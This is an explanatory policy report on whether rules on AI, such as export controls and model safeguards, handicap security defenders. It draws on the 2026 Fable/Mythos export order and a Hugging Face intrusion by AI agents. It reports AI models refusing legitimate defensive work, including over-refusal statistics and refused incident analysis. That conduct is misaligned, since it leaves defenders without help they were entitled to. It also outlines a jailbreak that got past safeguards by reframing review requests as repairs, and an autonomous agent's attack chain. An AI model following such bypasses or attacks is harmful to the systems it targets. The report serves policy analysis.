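# Do Rules on Lawful AI Users Handicap Defenders Against Attackers Who Ignore Them?

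## The argument that rules on AI help attackers, and how to test it

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect fraudulent payments, online platforms use it to find illegal images, and security teams use it to search their own software for flaws intruders could exploit. Some shops use it to match customers' faces against lists of known thieves. All of them work under rules that include data protection law, AI statutes such as the European Union's AI Act, export controls, and the conditions AI companies attach to their products. Fraudsters ignore requirements such as filing impact assessments. In this debate, a defender is anyone who lawfully uses a system to prevent or investigate attacks, fraud, abuse or theft, and an attacker is the person, group or AI agent the defender tries to stop.

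Many security professionals conclude that rules on AI handicap the side that obeys them, and some want an exemption for defensive uses. Critics reply that defensive systems make mistakes that harm innocent customers, benefit claimants and shoppers. The same rule can handicap defenders and protect people from these mistakes.

### The argument against the rules

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who is now an executive at the AI security start-up Corridor, makes the argument more fully than most. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two new models. Stamos organised a protest letter and explained why to Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Since 2025, he says, AI models have found software flaws better than nearly all human experts, and far more cheaply. Someone with a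 little security knowledge can point a model at an obscure program, find perhaps ten flaws, and turn one or two into working attacks, and people do this every day. Defenders therefore have to repair flaws and detect intrusions faster, and Stamos thinks they can do so only with AI. He argues that if a government takes the best models away, attackers switch to others that do nearly the same job, while defenders lose time. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* called it dangerous to take the best capabilities from defenders without good reason while adversaries advance so fast.

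The claim about switching depends on how people get access to a model. A hosted model runs on its owner's servers, where the owner can monitor and block what customers do. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, so the maker cannot stop an attacker by closing an account. Stamos's example is GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that is too large for a home computer but cheap to run at commercial data centres.

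Others apply the reasoning to different rules. David Bianco, who works at Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, writes about the safeguards that AI companies build into hosted models to refuse or block requests that look dangerous. Analysts who study malicious code have to make such requests, and in *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time they lose when a model refuses. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." Google had already warned in a 2024 white paper of a future in which "attackers can innovate but defenders cannot."

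Most of these people sell security products or AI, and they offer reasoning and anecdote more often than measurement. Not all of them oppose regulation. Stamos thinks rules on the underlying models are futile because open-weight models exist, but he wants rules or liability for consumer products such as apps that make fake nude pictures and chatbots that foster dependence.

### What defensive systems do to bystanders

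Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) notes that when people move to a safer neighbourhood or put bars on their windows, only criminals need worry. AI defences seldom affect only criminals. A fraud model scores every payment, a message scanner reads everybody's messages, and a face recognition camera records each shopper who walks in. These systems can only estimate who is guilty, so some innocent people have their accounts frozen or are stopped by a guard at the door.

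Matthew Rosenquist, a security professional, compares a security tool that causes losses to an insider attack by incompetent staff. For example, a filter against AI-written scams may delete important messages, or hackers may take it over. He gives this risk as one reason defenders adopt new technology later than attackers do. So part of the delay people blame on rules would remain even if a legislature repealed them all.

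Another objection is that an exemption for defensive tools could also benefit attackers. Software that finds flaws can be used for both defence and attack, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools built for detection may help malicious actors find a way in. An exemption therefore needs some way to tell who the defenders are.

### The offence-defence balance

Both camps are arguing over what security scholars call the offence-defence balance. Jervis, writing about states and armies, said that offence has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. He asked whether a state has to spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack.

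Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the answer as both sides spend more. Their model of cyberattacks supposes a system with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender D units, and each unit finds one flaw on average. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of such flaws, S, is

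E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose N is 10 and both sides make equal efforts. At one unit each, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the two sides rarely find the same one. The figure rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten, when the defender has found every flaw. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, made the related point to Google Cloud that a flaw the defender fixes is gone for good.

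The formula also shows how much a rule would have to reduce the attacker's effort to offset a reduction in the defender's. Suppose, for illustration only, that each side starts with eight units of effort, which leaves the attacker 1.6 usable flaws. A rule that cuts the defender's effort by a quarter, to six units, and leaves the attacker's unchanged doubles that to 3.2. To bring it back to 1.6, the rule would also have to cut the attacker's effort by half, to four units.

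The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and that defenders act on what they find. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, doubt that the last assumption holds for most companies. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. A firm that leaves known flaws open for months loses little if a rule prevents it from using a better way to find unknown ones. Analysts at the think tank CNAS (2025) describe another disadvantage that regulation does not cause: defenders must pay to protect every part of their systems, while attackers pay only to probe the part they choose.

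A weak defence therefore doesn't prove that rules weakened it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that scholars use "offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of an operation. It argues that asking how to shift the balance towards defence is probably more useful than asking which side is ahead. For a rule on AI, the question is which way the rule shifts that balance.

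### Five conditions

A rule on AI does defenders net harm only if all of the following hold.

1. The rule takes an ability from defenders, or delays it.
2. Attackers keep that ability, or have a substitute: another tool that gives them nearly the same thing.
3. The loss shows in outcomes, such as breaches or money stolen.
4. No exemption or verified access would restore the ability at acceptable cost. Verified access means giving vetted defenders a model with fewer safeguards than the public version has.
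5. The harm from weaker defence exceeds the harm that the rule prevents.

People who complain about regulation usually show that defenders have lost an ability, but assert the rest of the argument without evidence. The point about substitutes needs particular care, because a substitute that attackers can download is available to defenders too. Bianco accepts this and recommends that security teams keep a fallback model ready. He argues that defenders are still handicapped because most organisations lack the expertise to switch models in an emergency, but preparation makes switching easier.

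Evidence on outcomes is the scarcest. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating what AI can do in cyberattack and defence. Its contributors expect advances in AI to favour attackers in the near term and think they could favour defenders later, given sustained investment. This forecast covers AI in general and does not isolate the effect of any rule. Isolating that effect requires comparing breaches or losses before and after the rule, or between places with and without it.

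Where an exemption would work, it makes sense to write one and keep the rule for everyone else. The last condition covers the rule's effects on bystanders. A rule may let thieves take some money from a bank and still be worth having if it spares enough customers a false accusation.

The evidence comes from nine cases: US export controls, AI models that refused to help the company Hugging Face, verified access for security teams, European privacy law and domain-name records, scanning of private messages, bank fraud detection, welfare fraud systems, face recognition in shops, and schemes that permit supervised testing.

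### Who imposes the constraint, and what kind of burden it is

The rules that defenders complain about come from legislatures, governments and AI companies. A law passed by a legislature applies to everyone in a category, usually has written exemptions and takes years to amend. A government can also issue an order against a single company or product, and the order can take effect the same day. Stamos objected that the June order had no written standard behind it, so Anthropic could not know how to satisfy it. AI companies choose their own safeguards and can loosen them for chosen customers without legislation.

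People often treat these sources of restriction as one. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, begins with the safeguards that blocked defenders at Hugging Face, then warns Brussels and Washington against hasty legislation. But companies set those safeguards, so repealing a statute would not have removed them. His separate worry, that official scrutiny could delay the models defenders need, does concern the law. The sources also influence one another. Security leaders told Axios for *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government's order might discourage American companies from building tools for defenders at all. If so, an order against one company would tighten the safeguards of the others.

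Rules differ in the burdens they impose as well as in who writes them. A ban removes an ability. A delay does most damage during an attack, when an analyst needs an answer within the hour, and matters much less for a tool that a bank will use for ten years. A duty to document or disclose takes staff time but normally leaves the ability intact. Aubley (2026), in *The AI Cybersecurity Gap Between Attackers and Defenders*, complains that adversaries have no compliance reviews, approval chains or governance committees. These burdens are delay and paperwork, and companies impose a good deal of both on themselves.

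A disclosure rule can occasionally amount to a ban. Williamson's example is the AI Act's requirement that a chatbot tell people they are dealing with AI, which could spoil a chatbot that a defender uses to waste an attacker's time. He does not name any defender who has had to withdraw such a chatbot.

### How rules reach people who ignore them

Attackers depend on lawful businesses. A fraudster needs a bank account to receive the money, and many hackers rent the same hosted models as everyone else. A rule that binds the bank or the AI company can therefore hinder criminals even if they ignore it.

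SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. Over roughly three months, one person used the company's hosted coding agent, Claude Code, against seventeen organisations to harvest passwords, steal medical and financial records and write ransom demands. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but only after serious harm. A user of an open-weight model would have faced no such interruption. Bianco reports that state-sponsored hackers moved their work to models they ran themselves after they were banned from the leading hosted models.

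Closing off a service therefore works best against attackers who lack the skill or money to replace it. The National Academies' contributors similarly think that controlled access and export controls may slow the spread of offensive abilities but are unlikely to work for long. A few months' delay still has some value if defenders use it to repair their systems.

### False positives and precision

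Weighing harm to bystanders against harm from attackers takes some arithmetic, as an invented example shows. A bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments, so it flags 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones. The 9,990 are false positives, honest payments wrongly marked as fraud. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. More than nine in ten of the customers flagged have done nothing wrong, although the system is right about 99% of honest payments.

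This happens because fraud is rare. If 10,000 of the million payments were fraudulent, the same system would flag 9,000 of them and 9,900 legitimate ones, so its precision would be about 48%.

Such a system typically gives each payment a score, and the bank chooses the threshold above which it acts. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more fraud. The rates in this table are invented too.

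| Threshold | Fraud caught | Fraud missed | Honest payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 (70%) | 300 | 999 (0.1%) | 41% |
| Middle | 900 (90%) | 100 | 9,990 (1%) | 8% |
| Low | 950 (95%) | 50 | 29,970 (3%) | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 200 more frauds and flags about 45 more honest payments for each extra fraud caught. Lowering it again catches only 50 more frauds and flags about 400 more honest payments for each. A rule that pushes the bank back from the low threshold to the middle one is a real handicap, because the bank misses those 50 frauds, but it also spares nearly 20,000 customers from having an honest payment flagged.

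The harm from a false positive depends on how the bank responds to the flag. A text message asking the customer to confirm a payment is a nuisance, but freezing an account for weeks can leave the customer unable to pay rent. Some rules don't restrict detection and apply only to the response, for example by requiring a person to check the case before the bank freezes the account.

Safeguards on AI models also produce false positives when they refuse legitimate requests from defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams made to AI models while defending live systems in an American competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as equivalent neutral ones. All three models date from 2024,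 so the rate is weak evidence about those on sale now. The study also can't be used to calculate the safeguards' precision, the share of refusals that stop attackers, because every request came from a lawful defender.

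## US export controls: intrusion software in 2013 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments created these controls for weapons and civilian goods with military uses, but have extended them to tools that security teams depend on. In 2013 the United States and its partners agreed to control hacking software. Those controls turned out to cover ordinary defensive work, and the United States did not have a workable version until 2022. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed controls on two of Anthropic's models within hours and lifted them 18 days later.

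### What the 2013 controls covered

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that keeps common lists of items subject to export controls. Members change the lists by consensus each December, and each then writes the changes into its own law. In 2013, the 41 members added "intrusion software". Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy site, that the drafters wanted to curb exports of products such as FinFisher, which its parent company marketed to secret police agencies as a way to covertly install spyware on people's computers.

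Software counted as intrusion software if it was specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. It also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution to run instructions from outside. Spyware meets both conditions, but so do many exploits, the code that security researchers write to show that a flaw is real.

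The members listed the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. They intended to let researchers keep exchanging samples of malicious code while requiring the vendor of a spyware console to get a licence. But in export law "technology" includes technical information, so a researcher who explains to a software company how an attacker could exploit its product is arguably passing on technology for developing intrusion software.

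### The 2015 draft rule

The other members put the controls into national law while the United States held back, as Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, recalled in The Hill. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published the American draft in May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. The controls would have covered penetration-testing products, which firms use to attack their own networks in search of weaknesses, and private research on how to exploit flaws. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything able to use zero-day exploits, which target flaws unknown to the software's maker, and could have demanded an applicant's source code. The bureau said it would look favourably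 on exports to American subsidiaries and to the governments of a few close allies, and it expected to issue broad licences.

It also asked whether the rule would damage legitimate research, and it received almost 300 comments. Many commenters thought the entries covered far more than the drafters intended and would put a heavy licensing burden on ordinary security business. Many also feared that the control on technology could cripple research.

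American export rules do not apply to published information, so under the draft a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product could have posted a full account of the exploit online without a licence, but might have needed one to explain it privately to the German engineers who had to fix it. The draft therefore made the safer course harder, because private disclosure gives the company time to repair the flaw before attackers learn of it. The same problem arose inside American offices, because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export".

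There is some evidence that the controls hindered defenders. Hewlett-Packard had long sponsored Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers turn over serious flaws in browsers and other software. In 2015 it dropped out of the next contest, due to be held in Japan. Goodin (2015) reported in *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions* that, according to the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, the company's lawyers had spent more than $1 million researching the new rules. Ruiu complained to Threatpost that the controls stopped the good guys and did nothing to the bad ones. He also found Canada's version much clearer than Japan's, which suggests that some of the harm came from how individual countries wrote their rules.

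The controls did affect one seller of attack tools. VUPEN, which supplied zero-day exploits to customers including the US National Security Agency (NSA), announced that it would sell only to approved government agencies in approved countries, according to Just Security. The drafters wanted this sort of restraint, but it came from a company that was already obeying the law.

### How defenders got their exemption

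The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker committed to seeking the removal of the intrusion software controls. According to Lawfare, a national security law site, the American team, which by then included security experts, failed that December to persuade the other 40 members even to narrow the text. All the members agreed to changes a year later.

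The members changed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which fits a spyware operator's console better than a researcher's toolkit. They also excluded software that only delivers ordinary updates. Most importantly for defenders, they exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the control on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with those who have to deal with it. The exemption depends on who receives the information and why, so researchers can use it without belonging to a particular profession or being on an approved list. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, praised the result to CyberScoop.

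The United States took almost four more years to write the agreement into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets a company send controlled tools to most countries without applying. It excludes a few embargoed countries, government bodies in a longer list of countries that Washington considers a risk, and many private buyers in the riskiest of those. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies in the riskiest countries can still receive the hacking tools, and private parties there can take part in vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Most deemed exports need no licence either. An exporter loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

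The bureau expected 170 extra licence applications a year, costing exporters $2,520 in total. That estimate covers about half an hour of form-filling per application. It leaves out the lawyers who decide whether a company needs to apply, on whom Hewlett-Packard spent its million. The bureau then postponed the start to 7 March 2022, according to the logistics company Mohawk Global, more than eight years after the members first agreed the controls.

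Defenders were worst off before 2017, in countries that applied the original text. Since then, an exemption has covered the activities they cared most about, and using it takes little effort.

### June 2026, day by day

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted for Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. A week earlier President Trump had signed an order for the federal government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, as ABC News noted in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

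Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable's safeguards that week and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what happened next from the accounts of people on various sides. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him, including those of Anthropic's rivals. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

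On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a national security threat that they did not describe. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without government approval, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, leaving its older models running.

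Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the order meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

On Saturday 13 June the Chinese company Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Stamos cites, and pointed to the ban as evidence that nobody could rely on American models. Zhipu's shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Anthropic's engineers reached Washington by Sunday, the day Stamos's group published its open letter, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June.

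Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), contains twelve questions, including whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. The members understood that the department had used a power to impose licensing on a single company by letter. That power concerns risks of military intelligence use, and they asked for the factual basis for using it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the legal powers behind it were never meant for AI systems open to the public.

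On Friday 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all American organisations, but kept the controls on Fable 5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) also covered that day's news that OpenAI, at the administration's request, had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. The controls on both Anthropic models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, after about 19 days. The approved American organisations had gone without Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and other Glasswing members, including foreign ones, were still waiting for it.

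### What Amazon's researchers had found

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic sent the researchers' paper to Moussouris, who described their method in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the site of her company, Luta Security. She wrote that they used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they asked for repairs instead. They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, working by hand in several steps.

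Moussouris sees this as the daily routine of defence, in which people find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. Officials saw it as hacking ability. Both descriptions are fair, because a tester usually has to attempt the attack to check that a repair works, and the same script can show an intruder how to get into an unrepaired system. Stamos told Axios for *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the model's ability to write such proofs of concept seemed to have alarmed the White House.

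Anthropic then gave the same material to weaker models. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tried, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in these results because it wanted its best products back on sale and had filed to list its shares. It also chose the tests and published the results. Moussouris agrees with Anthropic, but she got the paper from the company and had signed the open letter.

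The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, though Anthropic's defenders sometimes conclude more from it. It provides little evidence of what an attacker could get from Fable 5 on difficult code with a better jailbreak, which was what worried the government. If the flaws were easy to find, weak and strong models would all find them, and the test would hide any difference between the models. Anthropic itself called the flaws in a demonstration it reviewed on 12 June minor and relatively simple.

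### Why the government acted

The administration published little evidence, and most of its case comes from officials speaking to reporters. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, explained its position on X, as Tom's Hardware reported. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the gap or withdraw the model, and when he refused, they "reluctantly" imposed the controls, intending to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem. An administration official told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue, and Anthropic says the government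 had explicitly approved the release of Fable.

The government ran its own tests rather than relying only on Amazon's word, according to a US official who did not give the results. When Anthropic proposed changes to its safeguards, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the changes inadequate and asked for more.

Singling out one company was not necessarily unfair either. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and an official told Axios that no other company's model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that it could make sure the national security agencies' defences were strong enough. By that reasoning, the order gave the agencies time to prepare, which can be useful even if similar models are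 a few months away.

Officials were also worried about China. They had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. They suspected one of these additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of Chinese ties. Anthropic quickly cut the company off on request, according to a source close to it. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the company, said the suspicion was baseless. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The worry about China helps to explain why the order included Mythos 5, since Amazon's jailbreak involved Fable's safeguards and was no reason to take Mythos from organisations that already had it with fewer safeguards.

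The weakest part of the government's case was its reported demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic and many security researchers believe no company can currently build these, so the order could never have ended on those terms, and officials eventually accepted less.

### The open letter and its critics

The letter that Stamos organised had 126 signatures when SC Media counted them, at least 26 from current or former heads of security. The signatories concede that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but deny that the models are uniquely good. They believe Amazon's technique enabled only secure code review, not offensive work. They want any restrictions to rest on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and to go no further than public safety requires. CyberScoop, in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique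 threat*, pointed out that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which can also find and patch flaws.

Moussouris, who served on the American team that renegotiated the Wassenaar text, sees the same mistake in both cases, a control broad enough to catch defenders that does nothing to impede attackers. But the procedures differed in an important way. The bureau put its 2015 draft out for comment, and the comments exposed its faults before it took effect. In 2026 outsiders could object only after Anthropic had switched the models off. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised this as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". However, a two-month comment period would have been useless to officials who feared that foreign hackers could copy the jailbreak within days. Officials have to use an emergency power before they can consult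 outsiders, and the members of Congress were asking for the standards that should govern its use.

Some opponents of the order also criticised the letter. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, wrote that the letter contradicts itself. Davi Ottenheimer, a security industry veteran, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat.

Korman has a point. If Fable 5 finds nothing that GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 would miss, defenders lost little in 19 days, because they could use those models too. If it finds much more, attackers would find the weaker models poor substitutes. Stamos partly answers this by distinguishing the two versions. Fable 5 will write a proof of concept, as other models will, but he told Axios that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor could turn proofs of concept into complete attacks without human help. If he is right, only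 the part of the order covering Mythos 5 deprived defenders of something they could not replace, and attackers were not supposed to have that model anyway.

### The price of reinstatement

Anthropic got Fable 5 back by making it block more requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check each exchange and stop the model from responding when something looks dangerous. Requests range from the plainly harmless to the plainly harmful, such as an order to build a chain of exploits. In between are ambiguous requests, such as a search for flaws in a program, which both defenders and attackers make. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block the harmful and ambiguous requests, along with the probably harmless ones closest to them. It calls this last group the safety margin.

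The margin is there because jailbreaks are inevitable. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers obtains something from the margin, which is probably harmless and still some way from the dangerous material. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate people with legitimate requests. It places Amazon's technique at the edge of this margin. Anthropic is most concerned about a universal jailbreak, which would open up a whole range of harmful uses, and said on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered one for Fable 5.

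The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic concedes that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI found Anthropic's early changes inadequate, unless the dispute was about more than the strength of the safeguards.

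Moussouris replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argues that coding and debugging are the everyday work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they are left with Fable 5, which keeps handing their requests to a weaker model. She expects other American companies to tighten their safeguards too, to avoid a similar order. She recalls that in the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so software makers shipped weak encryption and thieves could easily steal data.

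She has not measured the slowdown. Anthropic's own tests suggest it is limited for simple jobs, because Opus 4.8 found every flaw in the Amazon report. A defender whose request goes to Opus probably gets a usable answer on easy code but loses more on difficult code, where the stronger model would have been worth its price. The defender also faces delay and extra computing costs. The stricter classifier stayed in place after the order ended, but defenders may not be using it today, since Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 with new safeguards, as ITPro reported.

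### Did the order handicap defenders?

The order took an ability away from defenders. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that tools with Fable 5 built into them might stop working even if their staff were all American, and advised them to search their systems for hidden connections to the model. A security team that had prepared a fallback could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same evening.

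Attackers had substitutes for what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that no American order could switch off. But the evidence does not show that attackers had anything as good as Mythos 5, so the order did not leave them with a tool that defenders had lost. The order could still shift the balance toward attackers by reducing defenders' efforts but not theirs. The government's only answer to this is the suspected leak through the Glasswing list, and Anthropic had already closed the account involved.

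Nobody appears to have measured any harm to defenders in those 19 days. The signatories of the letter, Moussouris and Anthropic give no count of flaws that went unfound, repairs that were delayed or intrusions that a defender with Fable 5 would have stopped. Glasswing members could provide some of this data by comparing how many flaws they found and fixed in the weeks before, during and after the shutdown. The effect may well have been small, because the outage was short and other models stayed available. Breaches can also take months to discover, so an effect could have gone unnoticed. No official has pointed to an attack that the order prevented, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no jailbreak of the model that had led to a harmful result.

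An exemption would have prevented much of the harm. The American organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June included infrastructure providers and security teams of the kind Anthropic had been vetting since April, and the Commerce Department could have exempted them from the start. It could also have followed its own 2021 rule, which lets foreign nationals working in the United States receive most cybersecurity tools without a licence. That rule would not have solved the problem of Fable 5, though, because it depends on the exporter knowing something about the buyer. A company selling a testing tool to a bank has that knowledge, but Anthropic was supplying a model to hundreds of millions of people and did not know their citizenship or whether they owned the code they asked about.

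Whether the harm outweighed the protection therefore depends on how likely it was that someone would soon get Mythos-level help out of Fable 5. If officials were right to think it likely, 19 days without the model was a small loss. But the public evidence favours the critics, because testers found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work before release, and Amazon's technique was far from one. The critics' case is strongest on Mythos 5, where the order interrupted vetted defenders over a flaw in a different version's safeguards.

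Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it worked for many kinds of attack, needed little skill and was easy to find. It would score low if attackers could get the same help from existing tools, including weaker models. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before 12 June, they could have checked before the shutdown whether existing tools offered the same help, instead of arguing about it afterwards.

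## Hugging Face, July 2026: AI models that refused to help the defenders

A month after the government order in June, a defender ran into limits that an AI company had set for itself. An AI agent system, software in which language models carry out a long task step by step, broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. When the company's security team asked Anthropic's models to help work out what the intruder had done, the models refused much of the work. The team turned instead to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Stamos had given as an example of what attackers could use.

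### The intrusion and the blocked analysis

Hugging Face runs software that automatically processes the datasets its users upload. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in this software to run code on one of its machines. The agents then took control of the machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems, and used them to enter several internal clusters over a weekend. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, the company knew that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets its customers download.

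A longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. According to Forlini's (2026) account of it, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and comprised 17,600 actions. Most of the actions failed, but together they opened a route through the company's systems. The individual techniques were mundane, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The novelty was that an agent combined them from start to finish without supervision.

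Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI, a language model that sorts security alerts to separate real signals from daily noise. The connection between several alerts exposed the compromise. The system failed to raise the severity of the alert, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the July report. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

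The responders then had to work out which credentials the agents had touched, and which of their actions had done damage and which were decoys. The log held more than 17,000 events, too many to read by hand in reasonable time, so the team used AI models to analyze it. They first tried hosted models, which meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels that controlled the attack, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

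The first disclosure did not name the models. Forlini reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". According to noze, the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic diverts it to an Opus model, so the diversion may not help a defender handling real attack code.

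The team then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company says it used the model to do "in hours what would usually take days". The attack data, including the stolen credentials, also stayed inside the company because nothing went to an outside provider.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it, before they need it. It added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." Many who cite the incident leave that sentence out. The company makes money from open-weight models and had a commercial reason to criticize the safeguards, which makes its restraint more persuasive.

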